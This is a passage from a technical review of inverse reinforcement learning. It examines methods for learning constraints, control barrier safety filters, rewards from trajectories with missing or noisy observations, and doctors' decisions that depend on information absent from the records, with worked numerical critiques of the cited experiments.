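The errors varied between runs by about ten times the difference between the two versions. Even with one type, MOCI was far more accurate than the other methods had been, so most of its advantage probably comes from something other than allowing multiple types, such as learning the reward instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues describe the gain in likelihood as statistically significant, but it makes each trajectory only about 3% more likely.

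The experiment also doesn't fully separate preferences from constraints. Water is one of the reward features, and MOCI both gives it a negative weight and forbids it. A strong enough dislike of water would explain the same trajectories without any ban. Comparing experts with different preferences can show that a cell is avoided for reasons beyond one expert's dislike, but a dislike they all share still looks like a constraint.

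The threshold at which the greedy search stops largely determines which explanation the method chooses, and Shah and colleagues call adjusting it arguably the most critical step. Their method inferred the fewest false constraints with a threshold of 2. But at that threshold, the search adds a constraint only if it eliminates at least about 86% of the predicted behaviour, so it could miss many real ones.

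Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the number of types is rarely known in practice and that the method handles only hard constraints. They hope to apply it to cancer treatment, where patients share toxicity limits but differ in how they weigh survival against side effects. The method would first need to handle limits on totals, such as the cap on B.

### Turning a learned constraint into a safety filter

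A learner that has a constraint still needs a way to enforce it while a machine is running. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a filter that corrects a controller only when the controller is about to do something unsafe.

The filter uses a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is at least zero in safe states and negative elsewhere. Suppose the machine's state changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ when it receives the command $u$. The filter chooses the command closest to the original one that satisfies

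$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(B(x))\ge0$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition lets $B$ fall quickly when the machine is far from danger, but not at all when it reaches the boundary. For a robot that can set its velocity directly, $B$ could be the distance to a wall in metres, with $\alpha(B)=B$. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away.

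Yang and Sibai assume that the learner knows the dynamics and has a reference controller that can do the task but ignores safety. They adapt Kim and colleagues' method, replacing the known reward with this controller. The learner trains one neural network to distinguish the states that experts visit from those that the filtered controller visits. It uses this network to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, trains a second network, the barrier function, on those labels, and repeats the process with the improved filter. To save time in their experiments, Yang and Sibai trained the barrier function only in the last round.

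Qadri and colleagues found that learned constraints tend to forbid doomed states as well. This is an advantage here, because a barrier function has to exclude those states to intervene in time.

The table compares the method with a barrier function trained on the true safety labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the collision rate followed by the success rate.

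| Simulated task | Yang and Sibai | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a round obstacle | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% | 0% / 10% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5% / 95% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69% / 6% |
| Quadrotor | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% | 75% / 0% |

The learned constraint worked nearly as well as the true labels for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Training the barrier function in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9%, still about six times the rate with true labels. A neural barrier function is also not proven to satisfy the condition everywhere, so the filter can fail.

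The reference controller carries the same risk as a wrongly assumed reward. If experts depart from it for reasons other than safety, such as comfort, the filter will keep the machine out of some safe states.

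## Stretches of the trajectory that were not observed

Suppose the A-or-B data come from taxi drivers who choose between two roads to an airport. Of 120 trips, 60 go by each road, so the drivers are indifferent and the true reward gap is 0. But road A runs through a long tunnel, where the GPS trackers fail on 40 of the 60 trips, so the database holds only the start and end of those trips. Of the other 80 trips, 20 use road A and 60 use road B. This is the same 25/75 split as before, so the standard method infers a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of B.

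A learner can handle gaps in the record by ignoring them, by averaging over what the expert might have done in them, or by calculating how likely the expert was to get from one side of a gap to the other. All three methods can recover the right reward when the gaps occur at random, but to find the true difference in reward here, the learner must also model where the trackers fail.

### Using only the recorded stretches

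A learner that ignores the gaps uses every move whose start and end were both recorded. If a trip's record shows road links 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, the learner uses the moves from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 7 to 8, and skips the stretch between 3 and 7. Each remaining move still shows what the driver chose at a known place. If the trackers fail at random, the estimate is less precise than with full data, but it isn't biased.

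Discarding unobserved stretches is riskier for methods that match feature totals, such as the original maximum-entropy method. Suppose drivers spend 10 minutes of each trip in heavy traffic, but the record covers only 6 of them. A learner that compares those 6 minutes with predictions for whole trips will infer that the drivers avoid traffic more than they really do.

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016) also point out, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, that the learner may never find a weight for a feature that occurs only in places it can't see. An earlier method by Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi reduces these errors by limiting its predictions, like its observations, to places the learner can see, but it works only if the hidden area is the same for every trajectory.

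### Filling the gaps in expectation

Bogert, Lin and colleagues instead fill each gap with an average over everything the expert might have done in it. Write $Y$ for the recorded part of a trajectory and $Z$ for one possible version of the hidden part. The expert's average count of feature $k$ over $N$ trajectories becomes

$$\hat f_k=\frac1N\sum_{Y}\sum_{Z}P(Z\mid Y;w)\,f_k(Y\cup Z)$$

where $w$ holds the reward weights. For example, suppose two routes fit the recorded ends of a gap. One has two left turns and a probability of 70%, and the other has none. The learner then counts 1.4 left turns.

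The difficulty is that these probabilities depend on the reward, which the learner doesn't know yet. Bogert and colleagues therefore use expectation–maximisation, the same alternating procedure that MOCI uses to sort trajectories by type of expert:

1. Start with random reward weights.
2. Use the current weights to calculate how probable each version of the hidden parts is, and average the feature counts accordingly (the expectation step).
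3. Treat these averages as if they were real observations, and find new weights by ordinary maximum-entropy IRL (the maximisation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

This is based on the principle of latent maximum entropy, which Shaojun Wang and colleagues developed for data with hidden variables. With hidden data, the exact maximum-entropy problem is no longer convex and may have no simple solution. Wang and colleagues' approximation keeps the usual exponential formula for the probability of a trajectory. The procedure can still converge to weights that are only locally best, so Bogert and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest entropy.

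In the airport example, suppose the learner starts by assuming that half of all drivers take road B. It assigns 20 of the 40 lost trips to each road, which gives B 80 of the 120 trips, or 67%. In the next round it assigns 67% of the lost trips to B, and B's share of all trips rises to 72%. The share is 74% after the following round and converges to 75%. The reward gap is therefore 1.10, the same as if the learner had discarded the lost trips, because it has divided them between the roads in the same proportions as the recorded ones.

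Filling in the hidden part of a record helps more when the rest contains clues about it. In Bogert and colleagues' main test, a person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half the balls were soft clay, which a firm grip would squash. The cameras recorded where each ball went and how long each movement took, but not how firmly the person gripped. The grip was therefore closer to an unrecorded variable than to a gap in time. Gentle handling is slower on average, so the learner could infer the grip from the timing. Each method learned a reward from a single demonstration, and a robot arm then used that reward to sort 24 balls.

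| Method | Balls sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hidden part | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Compare visible parts only | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Expectation–maximisation | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Grip included in the data | 23 | 1 | 0 |

Expectation–maximisation did as well as a learner who knew the grip, but the reward it found was less accurate than the robot's behaviour suggests. When the data included the grip, the learner gave gentle handling a weight of about 0.50 for each of the two types of clay ball. Expectation–maximisation gave weights of 0.37 and 0.011. Even 0.011 was enough to make this robot handle the second type gently, but a robot that dropped balls more often when holding them gently might have gone back to squashing that type.

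### The probability of crossing a gap

The number of possible routes through a gap grows exponentially with its length. If every junction has three exits, ten missing moves allow 59,049 sequences. A learner who uses expectation–maximisation on a large network therefore has to sample only some of the routes. Mai and colleagues avoid listing routes. If a driver's record has a gap between links $u$ and $v$, their method calculates the combined probability of every route from $u$ to $v$ and puts it in the likelihood in place of the missing moves.

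The first step is to find the probability of each single move. The method assumes no discounting and, in effect, a temperature of 1. The value equation for the maximum-entropy model then contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is awkward to solve. Taking the exponential of both sides removes the logarithm. With $z_s=e^{V(s)}$, and with moves that always lead where the driver intends, the result is

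$$z_s=\sum_{s'}e^{r(s'\mid s)}\,z_{s'},\qquad z_s=1\ \text{at the destination}$$

This is a system of linear equations, $z=Mz+b$, which a computer can solve directly instead of by repeated updating. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then $e^{r(s'\mid s)}z_{s'}/z_s$. For example, if two roads to the airport have rewards of −2 and −0.90, $z$ at the fork is $0.135+0.407=0.542$, and the second road is taken with probability $0.407/0.542=75\%$.

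The system has a unique solution if no route can return to a link it has left, or if the entries in each row of $M$ sum to less than 1. The second condition requires large enough penalties on moves. At a junction with three equally good exits, for example, the penalty for each exit must exceed $\ln3\approx1.10$. If the penalties are too small, endless loops can have so much combined weight that the sum diverges.

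The second step finds the probability of getting from $u$ to every other link. Mai and colleagues write it as $\pi(s)$, with

$$\pi(u)=1,\qquad \pi(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s')\,\pi(s')\quad\text{for } s\neq u$$

A separate system for every gap would be slow in a large data set. The last step therefore combines all the gaps in trips to the same destination:

$$(I-Q)\,\Pi=D$$

Here $Q$ contains the single-move probabilities, $Q_{s,s'}=P(s\mid s')$. Each column of $D$ represents one gap and has a 1 at the link where that gap starts. The answer for a gap is the entry of $\Pi$ for the link where the gap ends. The slow part of the calculation involves only $I-Q$, which is the same for all these gaps, so extra gaps add little work.

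### Probabilities and expected visits

Mai and colleagues describe the entries of $\Pi$ as probabilities, which is correct if a driver can pass each link only once. Otherwise, each entry is the expected number of visits to $v$, which can exceed 1.

Suppose every driver at $u$ goes on to $v$, and 20% of drivers at $v$ circle the block and come back to it. The probability of reaching $v$ is 1, but the combined system gives $1/(1-0.2)=1.25$. The system for a single gap gives the same answer unless the loop passes through $u$, because it stops counting when the driver returns there. In general, the combined system gives

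$$\frac{P(\text{reach } v \text{ from } u)}{1-\rho_v}$$

where $\rho_v$ is the probability that a driver at $v$ will come back to it. Since $\rho_v$ depends on the reward, the error pushes the learner towards rewards that make circling more likely. The learner can correct it by dividing by the expected number of visits to $v$ for a driver who starts there, which the same matrix provides.

Mai, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations*, avoid the problem for single gaps by working backwards. They set the probability to 1 at $v$ and calculate the probability of reaching $v$ from every other link, which gives a true probability. However, the faster version that combines all the gaps counts visits instead, so the problem returns.

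The error was probably small in their road data. In the 2019 paper, all four learned weights are about −1 or lower, and one of them applies to every link. Adding a loop of four links therefore makes a route at least 50 times less likely. The error would be much larger for a robot that passes the same corridor on every patrol. If the patrol never ended, the expected number of visits would be infinite and the combined system would have no solution.

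The method also ignores how long a gap lasted, although most trackers record the time. It sums the probabilities of routes of every length. Suppose 60% of drivers go from $u$ to $v$ by a route of three links and 40% by a route of six. The probability of reaching $v$ is 1 whichever route drivers prefer, so the learner can infer nothing about that preference from the gap. But if the recorded time shows that the driver made six moves, the relevant probability is 40%, and the learner can identify the route. In a general network, the probability of getting from $u$ to $v$ in exactly $k$ moves is an entry of the $k$-th power of the matrix of move probabilities.

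Timing could correct the error in the airport data. If road A takes 25 minutes and road B takes 35, the arrival times show that all 40 lost trips used road A, and the estimated reward gap falls to 0. Bogert and colleagues' method can use this kind of evidence because its trajectories have one entry per time step and the number of missing entries is known.

### The taxi experiment

Mai and colleagues tested the 2019 method on 1,832 recorded trips, which they describe as taxi trips, through a network of 7,288 road links. The reward's four features were travel time, left turns, U-turns and a fixed penalty per link. With complete data, the method calculated the likelihood and its derivatives in 1.50 seconds, compared with 96.1 seconds for the usual repeated updating. The two methods found similar rewards that fitted the data almost equally well.

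The researchers then deleted one continuous stretch from each trip. They chose its length at random so that each link between the start and the end had a set probability of being missing, and they repeated every setting ten times. They scored each learned reward by how well it explained the complete trips.

Expectation–maximisation, the linear-system method and ignoring the gaps all did about equally well when the missing probability was below 0.4. At 0.9, the linear-system method was clearly best and varied least between runs. Expectation–maximisation did worse than ignoring the gaps when the missing probability was high.

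That last result is evidence against leaving out routes, not against expectation–maximisation itself. To save time, the researchers considered only routes of up to five or eight links through each gap, and dropped gaps that no such route could fill. The trips averaged about 20 links, so at a missing probability of 0.9 a typical gap was roughly 17 links long. The driver's real route was usually too long to be considered, so the learner filled the gap with shortcuts that the driver hadn't taken. With every route included, expectation–maximisation would increase the same likelihood that the linear systems aim to calculate exactly.

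The 2022 paper repeats the comparison on data it describes as car trips in Borlänge, Sweden. These are almost certainly the same data as before, since there are again 1,832 trips and the simple model fits them almost equally well. This time the researchers deleted links independently of one another, and expectation–maximisation sampled five routes for each gap. The table shows how much lower each method's log-likelihood was on the complete trips than that of a model fitted to complete data. The nested model lets the randomness of drivers' choices vary from link to link.

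| Model and share of links deleted | Ignore the gaps | Expectation–maximisation | Linear systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 10% | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Simple, 50% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Simple, 90% | 33 | 23 | 6.8 |
| Nested, 10% | 200 | 131 | 96 |
| Nested, 50% | 521 | 506 | 366 |
| Nested, 90% | 522 | 665 | 497 |

The linear systems did best in every row, but the practical difference is small for the simple model, where even the loss of 33 makes the average trip only about 1.8% less likely. The complete data contain over 37,000 choices and the simple model has only four weights, so a learner can discard most of the choices and still estimate the weights well.

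Expectation–maximisation was again unnecessarily handicapped, because the researchers drew routes according to their probability and then weighted them by that probability as well. Two routes with probabilities of 75% and 25% are therefore counted as if they had 90% and 10%. The double weighting may explain why the method did worse than ignoring the gaps even when only 10% of links were missing.

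The losses for the nested model are too large to come from missing information. When data are missing at random, the expected loss is roughly half the number of weights multiplied by the ratio of discarded to remaining data. Deleting 10% of links breaks about 19% of the moves between neighbouring links, so the rule predicts a loss of about 0.5 from ignoring the gaps in the simple model, close to the 0.35 in the table. For the nested model, which has seven weights, it predicts about 0.8, but the actual loss was 200. The likely cause is numerical. As Mai, Bui and colleagues note, the likelihood of the nested model is generally not concave, so a search can stop at a poor answer. These rows are therefore weak evidence about how best to handle gaps.

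The exact method took longer than ignoring the gaps, but its running time barely changed as the number of gaps grew. Expectation–maximisation was faster than the exact method when few links were missing and much slower when many were.

### When gaps depend on the route

In both experiments, the researchers deleted links without regard to where the drivers went. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. With the tunnel, however, a trip's chance of disappearing depends on the road the driver chose.

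Data that are missing at random fall between these cases: the chance of a gap depends only on things the record still contains. Suppose 100 trips start in a northern suburb, where drivers take road B half the time, and 100 start in a southern suburb, where they take it 90% of the time. The trackers fail on half of the northern trips, whichever road the driver takes. If the learner discards the lost trips and pools the rest, it estimates that 77% of drivers take road B, when the true share is 70%. Because the record still shows where each lost trip started, the learner can fill in the missing data using other trips from the same suburb, which gives the correct 70%.

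Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing information, even after accounting for everything in the record. The trips lost in the tunnel are an example. Ignoring them, filling them in and using the linear-system method all give a reward gap of $\ln3$. In the linear-system method, the lost trips don't affect the estimate because every driver reaches the airport, so the probability of getting from the start to the end of a lost trip is 1 for any reward gap.

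To find the true reward gap, the learner has to include the trackers in the model. Let $p$ be the probability that a driver takes road B, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the shares of trips that the trackers lose on each road. A trip then has one of three outcomes:

$$P(\text{recorded on A})=(1-p)(1-m_A)$$
$$P(\text{recorded on B})=p\,(1-m_B)$$
$$P(\text{lost})=(1-p)\,m_A+p\,m_B$$

If the learner knows that the trackers never fail on road B, then $m_B=0$ and every lost trip must have used road A. That makes 60 trips on each road, so $p=0.5$ and the reward gap is 0. The learner doesn't need to know in advance how often the trackers fail in the tunnel, because it can work that out from the number of lost trips.

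A learner who leaves the trackers out of the model will, with enough data, infer a reward gap of

$$g+\ln\frac{1-m_B}{1-m_A}$$

where $g$ is the true gap. The error depends only on the ratio of the two recording rates. Losing 90% of trips does no harm to the estimate, apart from making it less precise, if both roads lose the same share. In the airport example road A records a third of its trips and road B all of them, so the error is $\ln3$, and collecting more trips won't reduce it.

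A learner that knows nothing about where the trackers fail can still bound the reward gap. If all 40 lost trips used road A, the gap is 0. If they all used road B, there were 100 trips on B and 20 on A, and the gap is $\ln5\approx1.61$. Every value in between fits the record equally well. If the database had deleted the lost trips, the learner wouldn't know that any were missing and couldn't calculate even these bounds.

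Evidence about the trackers has to come from outside the ordinary trip records, such as from a map that marks tunnels or a few test drives on each road. If a test car disappears on two-thirds of its drives along road A and never on road B, the learner can use those rates as its model of the trackers.

### Watching robots from a fixed viewpoint

A robot that watches other robots usually knows where its sensors fail. In the patrol problem that Arora and colleagues study, steps are not missing at random, since whether a step is observed depends on where the patroller is. But if the patroller disappears for four steps, it must have spent all four in the hidden area. The watcher can therefore include only hidden places in the sum over $Z$. Expectation–maximisation then accounts for the sensor without a separate model of it.

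Bogert and colleagues tested expectation–maximisation in a simulation where a drone watched a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors to reach a safe one. The drone couldn't see into the forested sectors. The fugitive started each run in a random place and made five moves, each with a 90% chance of going as intended. The researchers measured how much value the fugitive would lose by following the policy the drone learned.

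When the drone ignored the forest, the loss stayed well above zero no matter how many runs it watched. The loss fell to zero with either expectation–maximisation or the older method that compares only visible places. In a second version of the experiment, the forested sectors changed from one run to the next. Only expectation–maximisation could handle this version, because the other two methods need a fixed hidden area.

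When there are several robots to watch, two experts working close together can block each other from view, a case that Bogert and Doshi consider in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*. The watcher may also not know how often the other robots' movements go wrong, which makes it hard to tell a patroller that slips while turning from one that chose to go straight on. Bogert and Doshi drop the usual assumption that the watcher knows this rate in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation*.

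A patrol also produces a continuous stream of data, and the watcher may have to act before it ends. Running expectation–maximisation on the whole record after every new observation would take too long. Arora and colleagues therefore divide the learning into sessions. In each session, the learner fills the gaps in the new trajectories only and combines the result with its previous average:

$$\hat f^{\,\text{new average}}=\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\,\hat f^{\,\text{old}}+\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\,\hat f^{\,\text{new}}$$

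For example, if 30 earlier trajectories averaged 2 turns each and 10 new ones average 3, the updated average is 2.25. The learner can then delete the old trajectories.

With this shortcut, the learner never revises the gaps it filled using an earlier estimate of the reward, whereas ordinary expectation–maximisation would recalculate all of them as the estimate improves. Early mistakes therefore remain in the average, although their influence shrinks as more data arrive.

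In simulated patrols, the session-based method seems to have learned about as well as the method that processes everything at once. It took much less time, so the watcher ran out of time less often and got past the patrol more often. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, report that the session-based method also did significantly better than a method that learns to imitate the expert from streaming data.

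### Noisy observations

Sensors often provide weak evidence instead of a clear view or none at all. The sound of the unseen patroller in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* is an example. The learner can use such evidence if it has an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation $o$ for every state and action. The probability of a complete trajectory $X$ then becomes

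$$P(X\mid o;w)\ \propto\ P(X;w)\prod_t P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The expectation step uses these probabilities to average the feature counts, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Several sensors can contribute to the product, each with its own level of noise. A complete gap is the special case where the observations are equally likely under every possible version of the hidden part.

Suppose the lost taxis carry microphones, which pick up an echo on 90% of trips through the tunnel on road A and on 10% of trips along road B. A learner believes that 75% of drivers take road B, then hears an echo on a lost trip. The odds in favour of road A are now $0.25\times0.9$ to $0.75\times0.1$, or 3 to 1, so this one noisy observation changes the most likely road from B to A.

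Other methods use variants of the same idea. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a method that predicts people's activities from noisy images and adds the log-probability of the observations to each trajectory's features. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends latent maximum entropy to noisy data and solves the resulting problem by expectation–maximisation. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) deals with blocked views and sensor noise together.

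A sensor can also pick up things that have nothing to do with the expert. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) considers a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a worker while other people and objects are in view. The method estimates both what the expert was doing and which source produced each observation, but it needs a complete list of the possible sources in advance.

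The first test of the method used a simulated grid of 25 cells. The learner watched 20 runs and received 40 observations at every step, drawn equally from the expert and each distracting source. With 13 distractions, only about three of the 40 observations came from the expert. The learner also had a rough guess about the source of each observation. In 80% of cases the guess gave the true source a probability of 0.6, and in the rest it gave that probability to a source chosen at random. Even with 13 distractions, the learner did nearly as well as one that knew the expert's exact movements. A learner that attributed every observation to the expert made no errors when there were no distractions, but its error rose quickly as they were added.

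In a larger simulation of onion sorting, which included blocked views, the method again came second only to learning from the exact movements. One reason to expect this is that the method can use indirect evidence, such as a reflection in a chrome surface that may show where an onion is when the worker's body hides it.

The appearance of such reflections is hard to specify in advance, so Bogert and Doshi let the learner revise its observation model during the demonstrations. They start with a model estimated in a controlled setting, where the expert's true state is known. This starting point matters because the learner estimates both the sensor and the reward from the same data. If it rarely sees the expert in some place, either the expert avoids that place or the sensor works badly there. The airport records have the same two explanations. Without outside evidence about the trackers, the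 learner's initial beliefs about them determine which explanation it accepts.

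## Information the expert had but the record lacks

A record without gaps can still mislead a learner if it omits something the expert relied on, as the treatment data omits blood pressure. In the example from Benac and colleagues, 25% of patients have low blood pressure and do best on treatment A, while the rest do best on treatment B, and the doctors always choose correctly.

Standard IRL treats prescriptions of A as poor or random choices, but no doctor made a mistake, and the inferred gap of 1.10 doesn't describe any patient.

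It isn't the average advantage of B either. If the right treatment is worth 5 units more than the wrong one for every patient, B's average advantage is $0.75\times5-0.25\times5=2.5$. If B is instead 20 units worse than A for patients with low blood pressure, its average advantage is $0.75\times5-0.25\times20=-1.25$. A hospital that had to give everyone the same treatment should then choose A, even though its doctors prescribe B three times as often.

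### Why the data cannot settle the matter

The 25/75 split could mean either that the doctors mildly prefer B for everyone and choose somewhat randomly, or that they choose correctly using information the database lacks. As with the unknown caps, more data of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

The learner therefore has to rely on a prior belief. Benac and colleagues say that someone who trusts the data collection might prefer the first explanation, and someone who trusts the doctors might prefer the second. They choose to trust the doctors.

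Repeated decisions about the same patient can provide some evidence that doctors used information the record lacks. If doctors choose randomly on each of two visits, 62.5% of patients will get the same treatment both times. If the choice depends on a blood pressure that stays the same, all of them will. But consistency doesn't prove that the doctors had a good reason, because each patient might have a doctor who always prescribes the same treatment.

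Measuring the missing variable is much more informative, even for a few patients. Suppose the hospital finds readings showing that ten of the patients had low blood pressure, and all ten received A. If the doctors had been choosing randomly, the probability would be $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million.

### The smallest change that makes the choices look right

Benac and colleagues don't try to reconstruct the missing information. They ask how much the reward would have to vary between trajectories for the expert's actions to look nearly optimal. Each trajectory $n$ gets its own set of numbers $z_n$, which stands for whatever the record lacks, and the learner solves

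$$\min_{\{z_n\},\,\theta}\ \sum_n\lVert z_n\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}d\big(a_{nt},\,\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big)\le\zeta$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded part of the state, $a_{nt}$ is the expert's action, and $\theta$ are the reward parameters. The function $d$ measures the mismatch between the expert's action and the best policy for that reward, and $\zeta$ is the total mismatch allowed. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is standard IRL.

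In the treatment data, each patient is a trajectory with one decision. Suppose the learner must give every recorded treatment a probability of at least 95%. This requires a reward gap of $\ln 19\approx2.94$ in favour of the treatment given. The standard gap is 1.10 in favour of B, so the learner must change it by 1.85 for each patient who got B and by 4.04 for each patient who got A, an average of 2.40 per patient.

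The size of $z_n$ means something only if the learner can't rescale it. If the reward contained a term $\phi z_n$ with an adjustable $\phi$, the learner could halve $z_n$ and double $\phi$ without changing anything else. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how $z_n$ enters the reward:

$$r_\theta(z_n,x,a)=\bar r_\theta(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,(z_n)_{k,a}$$

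The base reward $\bar r_\theta$ is the same for all trajectories. Each of the $K$ exponential terms is a kernel, a bump of height 1 centred on a point $\mu_k$ among the recorded states. Its height is 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$ from the centre and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. The coefficient $(z_n)_{k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ near that point, in trajectory $n$ only. For example, if a robot turns left at a junction on some trips and right on others, a kernel at the junction can favour the turn taken on each trip. The size of $z_n$ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

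### Why the base reward is frozen

Training has two phases. In the first, all the coefficients are zero, and the learner uses standard IRL to fit the base reward together with a neural network that estimates $Q$. The learner has no model of how patients' states change, so it uses the recorded transitions to keep $Q$ roughly consistent with the reward.

In the second phase, the learner freezes the base reward and fits the coefficients, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It can also move the kernels and adjust the $Q$ network. A second penalty keeps the network's estimates for $z=0$ close to those from the first phase.

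Without the freeze, the learner could improve the fit by changing the reward that all trajectories share, and the size of $z_n$ would no longer measure what the recorded data failed to explain. However, freezing the base reward may make the average change larger than necessary. In the treatment example, if the base gap rose from 1.10 to 2.94, patients on B would need no change and patients on A would need a change of 5.89, so the average would fall from 2.40 to 1.47. That solution makes B the default and changes the reward only for patients on A, whereas the frozen base reward keeps the gap that best fits the recorded choices.

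The frozen base reward is still the misleading one from standard IRL. Adding the coefficients gives a gap of 2.94 in favour of each patient's treatment, but that number comes from the 95% requirement. The data don't show how much the right treatment matters to the doctors.

### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method, called minimum-perturbation IRL, on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, a simulated agent moves towards a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden bit that is fixed for the whole trip. Two of the tasks add a second turn, which depends on the same bit in one task and on a separate bit in the other. The learner sees only the agent's position.

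The cancer simulator involves 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. Its full state contains the drug concentration, the time and the amounts of growing, dormant and damaged dormant tissue. The intensive-care data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure and about 100,000 hourly decisions. The doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

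In the table, accuracy is the share of the expert's actions that the learned policy matches. For navigation, it is measured only in the regions where the hidden bits matter, since standard IRL was nearly perfect elsewhere.

| What the learner sees | Accuracy, standard IRL | Accuracy with perturbations | Average size of $z_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one turn, one hidden bit | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
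| Navigation: two turns, one hidden bit | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two turns, two hidden bits | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all but dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time, dormant and damaged tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
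| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The perturbations grew as the researchers hid more useful information. In the intensive-care data, adding variables that barely predict treatment made almost no difference, as it should. The kernels also show where information may be missing. In the cancer simulator, when the learner was given only the time, standard IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations were near those months.

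### How much the accuracy shows

The higher accuracy is weak evidence for the method because the learner's coefficients are fitted to each trajectory's actions and then tested on those same actions. Benac and colleagues describe no held-out data. In the intensive-care experiment, each stay has 120 coefficients (four for each of 30 kernels) but only about 59 decisions. The penalty keeps many coefficients near zero, but a large improvement in fit is still unsurprising. Accuracy reached about 90% even when time was the learner's only input.

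Benac and colleagues also note that 90% is well above the 50–60% that the strongest earlier model-based methods achieved on this task. That comparison is unfair if the earlier methods had no coefficients fitted to each patient's treatments. A better test would fit the coefficients to the first half of each stay and predict the second half.

### How much the size shows

The size depends on several of the researchers' choices. In the treatment example, requiring a probability of 99% instead of 95% raises the average change from 2.40 to 4.05. At 95%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the value Benac and colleagues use, reduces the average change from 2.40 to 0.72. They acknowledge that temperature has this effect and keep the temperature fixed in all their comparisons. Kernel width matters too, since one wide kernel can replace several narrow ones. A size of 5.63 is therefore informative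 only when compared with sizes obtained under the same settings.

In the cancer and intensive-care experiments, the settings rank in the same order by size as by the error of standard IRL, so the sizes add little to the observation that standard IRL fits worse when the learner sees less. The navigation tasks provide better evidence, because standard IRL fits the two tasks with two turns about equally badly, but the size is 1.1 with one hidden bit and 2.7 with two.

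It isn't clear why, because the penalty doesn't count hidden bits. A trip with two left turns needs a change in reward at both turns, whether or not the turns are linked on other trips. If each kernel affected only one turn, the two tasks should need changes of about the same size. A kernel may have been wide enough to favour "left" at both turns with a single coefficient. Or the $Q$ network, which receives the coefficients as inputs, may have learned to use one coefficient at both turns without a matching change in reward. Benac and colleagues warn that the size of the change is meaningful only if $Q$ stays consistent with the reward, but they don't report how consistent it was. They also used a single set of demonstrations for each experiment and gave no error bars.

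A more basic problem is that the method can attribute any mistake to missing context. If the doctors preferred B by 1.10 for everyone but chose randomly, the average change in the treatment data would still be 2.40. If tired doctors made poor choices at night, the method would attribute those choices to missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the size is the amount of missing information needed if the experts acted nearly optimally, and the method doesn't test whether they did.

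A useful check would be to simulate doctors who follow the base reward with some randomness and have no extra information, then apply the method to their choices. If the resulting perturbations were about as large as those for the real doctors, the size of the real doctors' perturbations would not be evidence of missing context. Every reported experiment hides some information, so it is unclear how large the perturbations would be if nothing were hidden.

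### When a learner can match an expert who saw more

Researchers have separately studied when a learner can do as well as the expert despite the hidden variable. Copying the recorded behaviour is not enough, because a learner that gives B to a random 75% of patients reproduces the doctors' statistics exactly but chooses the right treatment for only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of patients.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of learning to drive from drone videos. The videos show the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simple numerical version, the human driver always succeeds and a learner that copies the recorded behaviour succeeds half the time.

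Their method needs a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The learner looks for a set $Z$ of recorded variables that satisfies

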